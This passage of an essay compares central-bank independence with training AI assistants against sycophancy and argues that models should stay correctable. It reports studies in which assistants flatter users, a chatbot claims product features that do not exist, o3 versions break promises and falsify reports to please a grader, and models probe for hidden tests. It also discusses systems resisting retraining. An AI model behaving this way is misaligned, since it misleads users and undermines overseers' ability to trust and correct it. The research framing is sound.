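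Omissions are the hardest to handle because leaving something out can feel like a matter of tone. An assistant that doesn't mention the rent to an excited woman with a coffee shop has changed the content of its advice, though it may seem tactful.

### Breaches that nobody sees

Anyone can see when inflation reaches 3.1%, but flattery is harder to detect because usually only the user it pleases reads it. Chan notes that users may not recognize that a model has manipulated them. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery because it was absurd enough to share online, and a milder version might have lasted for months.

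Pressure on central banks is often hidden too, yet a visible target can still limit its effect. *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure* (Halac and Yared, 2020) models a central bank when only the bank knows how much political pressure it is under. In the model, the best arrangement includes a cap on inflation. Suppose the bank would choose 1% inflation under light pressure, 3% under heavy pressure and 8% under extreme pressure. A 2% cap makes no difference in the first case and holds inflation at 2% in the second. In the third, the bank may break the cap.

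The bank usually respects the cap because breaking it makes the public expect more inflation, which harms everyone, including the bank. Outsiders need to see only the inflation rate, not the telephone calls. Halac and Yared also find that a cap tight enough to be broken occasionally can be better than a loose one if extreme pressure is rare.

A cap on unwarranted agreement could work similarly for AI. Outsiders wouldn't need to know how much weight a developer gives to users' ratings if they could see how often its assistant flattered people. But in the model, the public notices a breach and the punishment follows automatically. Users can't see an assistant's overall rate of flattery, and the experiment with warning labels suggests they don't discount flattery much even when they know about it. Someone would have to measure the rate and penalize the developer for exceeding the cap.

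Measuring the rate is feasible. If the true rate is about 5%, a random sample of 2,000 conversations will usually estimate it to within one percentage point, not counting the grader's mistakes.

### A mandate that someone could check

A checkable mandate for advice might contain the following terms, in which all the numbers are invented:

- The user chooses the goal and the tone. Her hopes do not change the assistant's figures or forecasts.
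- The assistant mentions any fact likely to change her decision, however gently it does so.
- When only the user's stated opinion changes, the assistant's verdict changes in no more than 3% of test questions.
- In a random sample of real conversations, unwarranted agreement and needless contradiction each stay below 5%.
- If either rate goes over, the developer explains publicly why, what it will do, and by when.
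- Users can ask for fiction, role play or plain encouragement, but a business that switches off the honesty rules must tell its customers.

The limit on needless contradiction serves the same purpose as the letter the Bank of England must write when inflation is too low. Without it, a developer could meet the other limit by making its assistant disagreeable. The mandate would also have to specify the grader and require the developer to recalculate earlier results whenever it changed graders, so that a difference in grading could not be mistaken for an improvement in the assistant. Even then, a developer that chose a lenient grader at the start could meet every limit with an assistant that still flattered people.

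## Who should judge the advice, if not the user?

A developer that stops letting users judge its assistant's advice needs another judge. Governments made a similar choice when they handed interest rates to central banks, and economists have worked out the tradeoffs between different kinds of delegate. Two of their proposals have close counterparts in AI training: appointing a banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and tying the banker's pay to inflation.

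### A banker with unusual tastes

The inflation-bias model needs one addition, a supply shock, ε, which stands for events such as a failed harvest or a jump in oil prices:

y = π − πᵉ + ε

People sign their wage agreements before the shock arrives, and the policymaker chooses inflation after seeing it. Minimizing the same loss as before now gives:

π = λk − λε / (1 + λ)

y = ε / (1 + λ)

The term λk is the inflation bias. The other term in the first line is a response that the public wants. When a shock cuts output, the policymaker lets inflation rise for a while to save some of the output. With λ = 0.5 and k = 4, the bias is 2 points. A shock of −3 would cut output by 3% if inflation stayed where people expected it, but the policymaker adds a point of inflation, so output falls by only 2%.

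In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who places "too large" a weight on inflation by the public's standards. In the model, this banker has a smaller λ. Lowering λ to 0.1 reduces the bias from 2 points to 0.4. But λ also affects the response to shocks, so the share of a shock that inflation absorbs falls from a third to an eleventh. The same shock of −3 now reduces output by 2.7%.

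Whether this is a good trade depends on how big the shocks are. Measured with the public's λ of 0.5, the smaller bias lowers the loss by 1.92, while the weaker response raises it by about 0.044 times the variance of the shocks. The banker with λ = 0.1 therefore does better than one who shares the public's λ, unless the shocks have a standard deviation above 6.6% of output, which would mean a very turbulent economy. A banker who cared only about inflation (λ = 0) would usually go too far. This banker has no bias but doesn't respond to shocks either, and does worse than the one with λ = 0.1 once the standard deviation passes about 1.4%. Rogoff's general result is that the ideal weight on inflation is large but finite.

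*Monetary Policy*, a set of lecture slides from Oslo (Midthjell, 2016), describes a refinement Susanne Lohmann proposed in 1992, in which the government appoints a conservative central banker but keeps the power to overrule them when a shock is very large. In Lohmann's model, the government never has to use this power. Midthjell adds that central bankers do not appreciate the idea.

### A banker with unusual pay

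Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, left the banker's tastes alone and changed the banker's rewards. Suppose the banker has the same λ as the public but loses t for every point of inflation. *Monetary Economics Notes* works through the algebra, which in the notation used here gives:

π = λk − t − λε / (1 + λ)

Setting t equal to λk, which is 2 in the example, removes the bias without changing the response to shocks. When the public expects no inflation and there is no shock, the first bit of extra inflation is worth 2 per point to the banker because it raises output, and the penalty cancels that gain. After a shock of −3, the banker values extra output more than usual, so the banker still chooses one point of inflation despite the penalty.

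| Banker | Inflation bias | Share of a shock that inflation absorbs | Output after a shock of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tastes as the public (λ = 0.5) | 2 points | One third | −2% |
| Conservative (λ = 0.1) | 0.4 points | One eleventh | −2.7% |
| Cares only about inflation (λ = 0) | None | None | −3% |
| Same tastes as the public, with Walsh's penalty | None | One third | −2% |

The government can apply this penalty by looking only at the inflation rate, without knowing whether there was a shock. Walsh's result holds even if the central bank has information that nobody else has. A similar penalty would be very useful for AI advice, because the assistant may know more about a subject than whoever is judging it.

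Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, showed that a government can get the same result as Walsh's contract by setting an inflation target below the rate it wants. For example, a banker told to aim for −2% would deliver 0% on average. Svensson thought targets looked much easier to implement than contracts. But the government has to know the banker's tastes fairly well. When it doesn't, Walsh's contract does better than Svensson's target, according to a Bank of England paper, *Incentive Schemes for Central Bankers under Uncertainty*.

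A contract only works if the banker cares about the reward. Chortareas and Miller (2006) point out in *The Walsh Contracts for Central Bankers Are Optimal After All!* that someone might take the job for its prestige and later earnings, then ignore a contract the government imposes. An AI assistant in training can't do this so easily, because the training algorithm changes the assistant directly, whether or not it "accepts" the penalty.

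### Why training amplifies agreement

To set a penalty of the right size for flattery, a developer would need to know how strongly training pushes the assistant towards it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for an idealized version of RLHF, which looks for the assistant that maximizes:

average reward − (1/β) × KL

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's answers have drifted from those it gave before this stage of training. A larger β gives reward more weight relative to drift. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

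Suppose a user states a false belief, and the assistant originally agrees with it 30% of the time. The reward model gives every agreeing answer 1 point and every correction 0. With β = 1, agreement rises to 54%, and with β = 2 it rises to 76%. If the assistant had originally agreed only 1% of the time, β = 2 would raise this to 7%. This training amplifies a tendency the assistant already has, so it does the least damage where the assistant already corrected the belief consistently.

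By the same formula, agreement with a mistaken user rises if the average of e^(βr) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the corrections. When β is very small, this means that the agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When β is larger, the highest-scoring answers in each group matter more, so the group with the higher average reward may not have the higher average e^(βr).

For example, an assistant might have ten equally likely ways of agreeing with a false belief and one way of correcting it. Raters prefer nine of the agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that they prefer it only 1% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the nine score about 0.4 points above the correction and the tenth about 4.6 points below it, so agreeing answers score slightly worse on average. Training with β = 1 nevertheless raises the rate of agreement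 from 30% to about 37%, because it makes the nine milder answers more common while almost eliminating the fawning one. Raters who hate crude flattery can therefore still train an assistant to agree with false beliefs more often.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

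The reward models therefore favoured the truth on most questions. Shapira and colleagues then had an assistant write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward favoured it and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The assistant was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it. These questions had known answers, though, and the share on which the reward favours agreement could be quite different for advice about a business or a marriage.

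### A penalty for siding with a mistaken user

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount, c, from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user who is wrong. They look for the smallest change to ordinary RLHF that stops it from making the assistant more sycophantic, and find:

c = (1/β) × ln(M₁ / M₀)

M₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the original assistant's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the average over its corrections. If M₁ is smaller than M₀, no penalty is needed and c is zero. c is exactly 1 point in the example where agreeing answers score 1 and corrections score 0, and about 0.3 points in the example with the fawning answer.

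This agreement penalty has almost the same form as Walsh's contract. Both impose a penalty equal to the size of the temptation and leave other choices unchanged. Walsh's banker responds to shocks as before, and because every agreeing answer loses the same amount, training still rewards a clear one more than a muddled one. The penalty is also no stricter than necessary. It only returns agreement to its level before RLHF, so an assistant that agreed with 30% of false beliefs before RLHF would still agree with 30% of them afterwards.

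The analogy fails because the two penalties require different knowledge. Walsh's penalty applies to all inflation, including inflation that was the right response to a shock, so a published price index is enough to apply it. The agreement penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so someone must already know whether the user is wrong. A developer could avoid this problem by penalizing all agreement, but that would do harm when users are right. Suppose an assistant originally agrees with 90% of true statements, and agreeing answers score half a point higher. Ordinary training with β = 1 would raise agreement to 94%. With a one-point penalty on all agreement, it would fall to 85%, and the assistant would contradict about one correct user in six.

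The developer could instead apply the penalty only to training questions with settled answers, and hope that the assistant learns to be equally frank about coffee shops. That would need testing. A program would also have to detect when the assistant agrees with the user, which is difficult. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often imply their opinions, that neutrality can look like mild endorsement, and that an assistant trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its faults. For example, an assistant that left out the rent might never trigger the penalty. Central banks can't exploit faults in the inflation measure this way, at least where independent statisticians calculate it.

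Walsh's simple penalty also assumes that the banker wants what the public wants, apart from the temptation to inflate. *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* notes that a banker with different aims would need a more complicated contract. A reward model trained on users' ratings may differ in many ways from what users need, and removing its bias toward agreement corrects only one of them.

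The right penalty also varies from question to question. Setting it separately for each takes a lot of resources and may not carry over to new questions, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all. For example, the reward might favour agreement by 0.2 points on history questions and by 1.8 points on family quarrels, with the assistant originally agreeing with 30% of mistaken users on both. With β = 1 and a penalty of one point, agreement would fall to 16% on history and rise to 49% on quarrels. The average would barely change, but advice about quarrels would get much worse.

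Economists faced the same difficulty. Svensson found that when shocks have lasting effects on employment, a constant contract removes the average inflation bias but not the part that varies with circumstances. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's 'Conservative' Central Banker Restored*, conclude that a conservative banker can then be useful even when contracts are available. A developer might likewise combine a penalty with some general training in resisting pressure.

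The penalty provably works in the idealized model with a perfect detector, but Shapira and colleagues did not train an assistant with it. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. That result makes the general approach promising, but we don't know from it whether this particular penalty keeps the other benefits of RLHF.

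### When firmness becomes stubbornness

General training in resisting pressure can make an assistant respond too little to new information, much as the conservative banker responds too little to shocks. If the woman planning a coffee shop only asks "Are you sure?", the assistant should keep its answer. If she says that the landlord has cut the rent by $3,500 a month, it should change its answer, because the shop would now make $360 a month instead of losing $3,140.

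In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can teach a model to tell such cases apart. They used four small open models and four sets of questions, covering common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and arithmetic. When a model's first answer was right, they applied pressure by suggesting a wrong answer and asking whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, they gave the model a note with evidence for the right one. They presented the note as a reference in some tests and as the user's opinion in others.

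Before extra training, Meta's Llama 3.1 changed 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure. It corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers after seeing a reference note, but only 53.9% when the same note was presented as the user's opinion. All four models corrected their wrong answers less often when the information came from a user than when it came from a reference.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On the fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 abandoned correct answers less often after the training, by 32.9 percentage points. But the rate at which it corrected its mistakes fell by more than that, by 53.7 points after a reference note and 48.9 points after a note from the user.

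The trade-off was common but not universal. Training made models give in less in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, at least one measure of learning from evidence got worse, sometimes only slightly. On obscure facts, the same Llama model got better at both not giving in and learning from evidence. Training on both skills together helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations it still failed to improve both.

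In Rogoff's model the trade-off arises because one number, λ, controls both the temptation to inflate and the response to shocks. Ma and colleagues found a similar overlap inside their models. Of the 50 artificial neurons that contributed most to giving in on the misconception questions, between 32 and 45 were also among the 50 that contributed most to learning from evidence. Attempts to adjust the two behaviours separately had modest success, though larger models may separate them better. The researchers also tested only accurate evidence. A real user may supply a bad source, and then some stubbornness is useful.

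A developer that measured only how often its assistant gave in would have counted the training on fact-checking questions as a success. Developers need to test the assistant with good arguments as well as mere insistence, just as a government should judge its central bank by how it handles shocks as well as by average inflation. One possible rule, based on Lohmann's override, is that the assistant holds its position by default but works the problem out again whenever the user supplies a new fact.

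### Whoever judges becomes the new audience

Replacing the user with another judge does not stop an assistant from trying to please. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether models learn to aim for whatever earns reward from their grader, the automated process that scores answers, even when the developer wants something else. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that developed its abilities without safety training.

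The researchers could not just tell a model what the grader wanted, because a capable model may suspect a test and change its behavior. So they trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task.

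The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version's figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

In tests where the grader disagreed with users, the company's leadership or the law about harmless matters of coding style, the late version also sided with the grader more than the early one did. Its choices between the other authorities changed much less. The rise was clear on some coding tests but mixed on others. The researchers tested unfinished versions of the model, so the results do not show how the released o3 would have behaved. They also did not test personal advice, and an assistant trained mainly on conversations might pay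 more attention to users than to a coding grader.

The 9% figure is encouraging because it suggests that rewarding honesty produces honest behaviour, but that behaviour depended on what the model believed about its judge. A government appoints Rogoff's banker because the banker already dislikes inflation and will go on disliking it when nobody is watching. Training an assistant to satisfy a strict judge may produce a similarly lasting dislike of flattery, or it may only teach the assistant to predict what the judge wants. The assistant would behave the same way in either case while the judge is there. So it matters a great deal whom each possible judge is trying to please, because the assistant may learn to please the same people.

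Experts are the obvious substitute for users. An accountant is right about business plans far more often than most people who want to open a café. But accountants have reputations to protect, and approving a plan that fails is riskier for them than rejecting one that would have worked, because nobody finds out about the second mistake. An assistant that learned from such experts might discourage too many people. Experts are also expensive, so they could judge only a small sample of answers. The developer would then train a reward model to imitate their judgments, and the assistant would learn to score well with that model rather than with the experts themselves.

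Paid raters told to check facts cost less, and they have no personal stake in the advice. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement either because it seems kind or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person asking also judges the answers. They did not test this, but the contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment is consistent with it.

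Independent raters help less when a mistake is popular. If 40% of people believe something false, a user who has just stated it will probably reward agreement, while a randomly chosen rater who relies on memory will reward it about 40% of the time. A majority vote of three such raters would be wrong 35% of the time. But if 60% of people believe it, the vote would be wrong 65% of the time, and adding raters would make errors more likely. Looking the facts up should help in both cases, provided the developer pays for the time it takes. Raters mainly need to please whoever pays them. If the developer checks their work by comparing them with each other, a careful rater who finds that the majority is wrong will look careless. Raters then have a reason to agree with each other, just as workers in Prendergast's yes-man problem have a reason to agree with their boss.

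A developer can afford to have an AI judge score every answer, and can hide the user's hopes from it. For example, the developer could give the judge the coffee shop's figures without mentioning that the owner has already chosen a name. Some clues would remain, because an answer that begins by congratulating her reveals her feelings. An AI judge applies the developer's rubric, so in effect it rewards answers that would please whoever wrote the rubric, and the experiment with rubrics for supportiveness showed how easily a well-meaning author can reward agreement. If the judge itself was trained on people's ratings, it may also have learned to favor flattery as the raters did.

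An automatic check, such as a program that verifies a sum, gives the same result whether or not the user is pleased. Shapira and colleagues argue that if such a check does favour agreement, its designer has specified it badly. But the assistant may learn to satisfy the check instead of doing the job. Højmark and colleagues report that some versions of o3 searched for the script that would grade them. They also cite an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organization, in which the model used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a hidden set of tests.

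Checks also cover only part of most advice. A program could confirm that an answer gives the coffee shop's monthly loss as $3,140, but an assistant could pass that check by mentioning the figure once, after five paragraphs of praise. An AI judge might notice that the answer buried the loss, and an accountant might notice that the owner forgot about tax, but neither they nor the program could tell how much the shop matters to her.

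## Does protected tenure make sense for a model that must stay correctable?

Central bankers usually keep their posts until their decisions have taken effect, so they can be judged on the results. A rater, an accountant or an AI judge who scores an answer within minutes has to guess how the advice will turn out, so evaluating AI advice later would be useful. But tenure also makes officials hard to dismiss, even if the results are bad. Giving a model that protection would be dangerous, because developers often discover a model's faults only after they release it.

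### What long terms are for

The seven members of the Fed's Board of Governors serve 14-year terms. One term ends every two years, so a president who waits for terms to run out can fill only two seats in four years. A rate rise may take up to four years to have its full effect on prices, so a governor who serves a whole term will still be in office for most of the results. But according to *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now* (Irwin, 2026), governors in recent decades have tended to leave early, particularly after a spell as chair or vice chair.

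Eggertsson and Le Borgne (2005), in *Dynamic Incentives and the Optimal Delegation of Political Power*, explain why a secure post might make an official better at the job. In their model, an official makes one decision in each of two terms, such as whether to raise or lower interest rates:

Chance of being right in the first term = ½ + θ + e₁

Chance of being right in the second term = ½ + θ + βe₁ + e₂

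Here θ is the official's ability, e₁ and e₂ are effort in the first and second terms, and β is how much first-term effort still helps in the second. Effort e lowers the official's payoff by ½αe². For an official sure of serving both terms, first-term effort raises the chance of being right at a rate of 1 now and β later, so the official chooses e₁ = (1 + β)/α. An official who expects to serve only one term chooses 1/α. If β is 1, the secure official works twice as hard in the first term. Eggertsson and Le Borgne trace the idea to Alexander Hamilton, who argued in 1788 that people take more care of what they hold securely.

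A secure official can also ignore public opinion. An official who must win re-election can do what the public thinks best. If that choice turns out to be wrong, voters don't blame the official, because they made the same mistake. Unlike in Maskin and Tirole's model, nobody has hidden aims, and voters learn who was right before they vote.

The paper includes a numerical example, with α = 100 and β = 1. Half the candidates are capable and half are not, and the capable ones are right more often by either 20 or 40 percentage points. These values imply the following chances of a right decision in the first and second terms:

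| Official | Ability gap of 20 points | Ability gap of 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| Has tenure | 62%, then 63% | 72%, then 73% |
| Faces election, uses own judgement | 62%, then 63% | 72%, then 76% |
| Faces election, follows public opinion | 60%, then 62% | 70%, then 72% |

The 76% comes from voters dismissing officials who got the first decision wrong. Dismissal for bad results is therefore valuable when candidates differ a lot in ability. But with these numbers, an official who faces election prefers to follow public opinion, which guarantees re-election, so voters never get the 76%. Tenure produces better results than elections in this example, but only by a percentage point or two.

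Hamilton's argument doesn't apply to AI, because a model doesn't decide how hard to study based on how long it expects to be in use. The point about shared mistakes still applies, since judging advice by its results works only if the judges count mistakes they would have made themselves. If the woman with the coffee shop runs out of money and concludes that nobody could have seen it coming, she will forgive the assistant that encouraged her.

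### When a president can dismiss the governor

Eggertsson and Le Borgne assume that politicians can make a binding promise not to fire the official. In Turkey they could not. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed one central bank governor in July 2019, another in November 2020, and a third, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after Ağbal raised the main interest rate to 19% with inflation at about 16%. Ağbal's successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, began cutting the rate that September and had lowered it to 14% by the end of the year. In October 2022 official inflation passed 85%. Energy prices were raising inflation in most countries, but in the euro area it peaked below 11%.

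Kavcıoğlu kept the post for more than two years, so a count of dismissals would have made the bank look more stable just as inflation began to rise sharply. Turkey is an extreme case, but it fits what Bolhuis and colleagues found about political changes of governor.

### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

American law lets a president remove a Fed governor only "for cause". On 25 August 2025, President Trump told Lisa Cook that she was dismissed, citing allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. Cook, who denies the allegations, sued, and on 9 September a district court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued. Six days later an appeals court declined to suspend the order.

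On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court also declined, by five votes to four. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that courts can review a president's reasons for removing a governor, and that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before losing her post. The hearing could be modest, perhaps only in writing.

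The Court only partly defined "cause". It rejected the government's definition, which covered any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness, as too lenient. It also rejected Cook's, which covered only failings such as neglect of duty, as too strict. The threshold is "substantial" and depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. The Court did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud, or whether the president could remove her for it.

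On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled that presidents may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. This overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected many independent agencies, according to *SCOTUS*, a summary of both cases by the law firm Jones Day. The majority in Cook's case made an exception for the Fed because the country's first national banks had also been free of political control.

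The Fed's protection may be less fragile than the five-to-four vote makes it look. Justice Clarence Thomas thought the alleged fraud was sufficient cause, and would have struck down the protection if the Court had to decide the question. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected to settling so many new questions before the lower courts had established the facts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the Fed's constitutional status was outside the scope of the case, though she also saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

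Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, has called Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice as Fed chairman, a "sock puppet" of the administration. Only one Senate Democrat voted to confirm him. Yet Warsh joined September's unanimous vote to raise rates, and 12 of the 18 top Fed officials expected another rise by the end of the year. When reporters asked about Trump's trade threats, Warsh said that "independence is a two-way street", as Irwin reported, and that the Fed leaves trade policy to others.

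Three weeks after the rate rise, the White House tried again to remove Cook. The Supreme Court had noted that Trump could remove her if he gave her proper notice and a chance to respond. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that he set up a committee of inquiry and wrote that Cook "shall" attend a hearing on 5 November. The committee's three members are Trump's top economic adviser, his choice for labor secretary and his pick to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

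The White House moved the November hearing to 14 December, according to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026). In mid-November Cook declined to attend. Her lawyer called the committee a façade for "a predetermined decision", as ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported, but said Cook would reconsider if the White House changed the panel and gave her time to prepare. Officials have threatened to go ahead without her and to hold her absence against her.

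Tenure has kept Cook in office for more than fifteen months after the president tried to dismiss her. It let her vote for another rate rise in October, but she was outvoted, and September's rise would have passed without her, so her presence has not visibly changed either decision. Nobody can observe how the attempt to dismiss her affected the other governors, who may have become more cautious or more stubborn. Warsh's conduct shows that a president's own appointee can disappoint him, although September's rise was not a very severe test, since leaving rates alone would have damaged Warsh's credibility with markets and colleagues.

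Other institutions also protect the Fed. The Democrats won the Senate in November, and Irwin expects them to block any nominee they consider too close to the administration. Firing Cook might therefore leave her seat empty rather than let Trump fill it with an ally. In Turkey, the president could dismiss the governor and choose a replacement just as easily.

### Judging advice after the results are in

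An AI developer can delay judgement of a model's advice, as central bank tenure does for policy, without protecting the model from dismissal. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on judgements that customers made either before or after learning how their purchases had turned out.

A typical customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution, and the shop has three televisions. The chatbot can see their features, but the customer has to ask about them. After the conversation, the customer buys one or leaves. In ordinary training, the customer then compares the service with another chatbot's. In hindsight training, the customer first finds out whether the television has 8K resolution. A larger AI model played the customers and simulated what happened after each purchase, and each chatbot learned from 10,000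 comparisons.

Liang and colleagues also gave each customer a score for the purchase itself. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so someone who spends $1,860 on a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

In one set of simulations, the chatbot trained on immediate judgements learned to claim features the products didn't have. Its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average score was −0.71. The chatbot trained with hindsight had a lower satisfaction rating, 0.41, but its customers scored 0.18.

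The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways:

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so a developer looking only at those ratings could not have told which one was misleading its customers. Honesty barely lowered the second chatbot's approval. It would probably lower approval more among users who care about the answer, such as people who have already chosen a television and told their friends about it, but the study included no one in that position.

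The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate. A customer who rates the service immediately relies on expectations the chatbot has just shaped, so the chatbot can earn a better rating by making her too optimistic. The simulation doesn't take the conversation as input, so even if it is wrong, the chatbot can't bias it in its own favour. When Liang and colleagues used a much weaker model for the simulation, customers' average score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

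For the coffee shop, a developer could give a simulator the owner's figures but not the assistant's answer, use it to work out what would happen if she opened the shop, and show the result to a judge. The simulation would have to run long enough, because after six months she would still have about $41,000 of her $60,000, and a judge might call the shop a success. Liang and colleagues prove that the largest possible error from stopping early shrinks with each further period the judge sees, by a constant factor equal to the weight people give each period relative to the one before. If she cares 5% less about each month than about the previous one, a one-year simulation leaves out 54% of what matters to her, and a five-year simulation leaves out 5%.

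### What hindsight costs

Waiting for real outcomes would remove the need for a simulator, but by the time the woman's savings ran out, the developer would probably have replaced the model that advised her. The developer would also have to follow users' lives for years, which many would reasonably refuse. A single outcome is also partly luck, so an assistant that gives a shop a 30% chance of success isn't wrong just because the shop succeeds.

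Some developers may want to use a much quicker kind of hindsight, as in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), which treats the user's next message as evidence about whether the previous answer was good. This works well if the user writes that she had asked for a one-word reply. But if she answers an honest verdict on her shop with "that's really discouraging", her message shows that she is displeased but gives no information about the shop, so it isn't useful for judging the verdict.

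Simulation takes more computing than ordinary training because it requires simulating a future for each answer. This was manageable for the small models that Liang and colleagues used: creating a set of training data took a little over two days, and training took another one or two. A larger problem is that the assistant learns the simulator's mistakes. The assistant can't manipulate a simulator that never sees its answer, but if the simulator wrongly predicts that most cafés thrive, the assistant will learn to be too encouraging. Nobody can reliably simulate whether a sister will accept an apology, whereas whether a television has 8K resolution is a settled fact.

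Hindsight can also miss bad advice. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable. The purchase looked like a success because the judge saw its outcome but not the cheaper dishwasher the customer had missed.

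Advice against doing something creates the same problem, because nobody learns how the rejected plan would have gone. An assistant trained on such outcomes could become too discouraging. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a decision both by its outcome and by how it compares with the best alternative. A simulator allows this comparison by running both futures, such as one in which a user opens a shop and one in which she doesn't.

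It is also unclear how far the honesty spreads beyond the training task. After training on shopping alone, one model did better on tests of invented facts, but its sycophancy hardly changed. Sycophancy was measured by how much the model's answers shifted when the user's preferences changed. It fell from 68.5% to 66.7% after training with hindsight, and rose to 70% after training on immediate judgements. A developer would probably need to train with hindsight on personal advice itself.

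### Why a model should not have tenure

Eggertsson and Le Borgne's main objection to tenure is that society may be stuck with an incompetent official. They consider this a modest risk at the Fed, because a candidate's qualifications are fairly easy to check and people broadly agree on the Fed's aims. A model's faults are harder to find in advance. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery, and standard sycophancy tests failed to flag an assistant trained by Williams and colleagues that gave harmful encouragement only to vulnerable users. A faulty model can also do more damage than a bad governor, who has one of the Fed's twelve votes on interest rates, because it may advise millions of people at once.

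OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within four days of its release. If models had the protection that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook has, the company would have had to keep that version in service while it gathered evidence and held a hearing.

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, also asked that such a system not deceive people and that it tend to repair its safety measures if they break. AI systems may not be corrigible by default. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) points out that a system that has learned only part of the intended goal often has a reason to avoid further training, which would change its current goal.

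Suppose an assistant being trained to be honest has so far learned only to contradict people. If the developer has also taught it to protect its values from change, it will protect this habit, and the developer may never be able to finish teaching it honesty. An honest assistant taught to protect its values would resist just as firmly, so the developer couldn't tell from the resistance alone which kind it had made.

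Hudson proposes changing the system's goal so that it chooses each action according to the reward it would expect if it could prevent updates without giving up any reward. Because the calculation already assumes this ability, the system gains nothing by actually preventing an update. Hudson found that this produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid-based simulations and in language models that were given the goal in their prompts. This evidence is early and doesn't show that the method would work in training a commercial assistant.

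An assistant can be firm with users and still be correctable. Hudson defines corrigible goals as ones that allow changes requested through designated channels, and a user who insists that her shop will succeed is not one of those channels. The assistant can refuse to change its figures for her and still accept retraining by its developer. Similarly, Cook can defy the president over interest rates but would have to obey a court.

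A harmful update can also come through the designated channel, as GPT-4o's did, and a correctable model won't stop it. But a developer that keeps the previous version can restore it, as OpenAI did, whereas a model that resists correction may be much harder to repair. It therefore seems better to accept the risk of bad updates and check for them than to build a model that resists all updates.

The model could perhaps help to find them. Under the definition in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, an AI agent may not prevent a shutdown request but may encourage one, for example when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. Similarly, a developer could ask its current assistant to assess a planned update, record any objection, and then decide for itself. This would resemble Cook's dissent in October, which put her view on record without changing the interest rate. The objection would be weak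 evidence, since a flattering assistant might approve anything its developer proposed.

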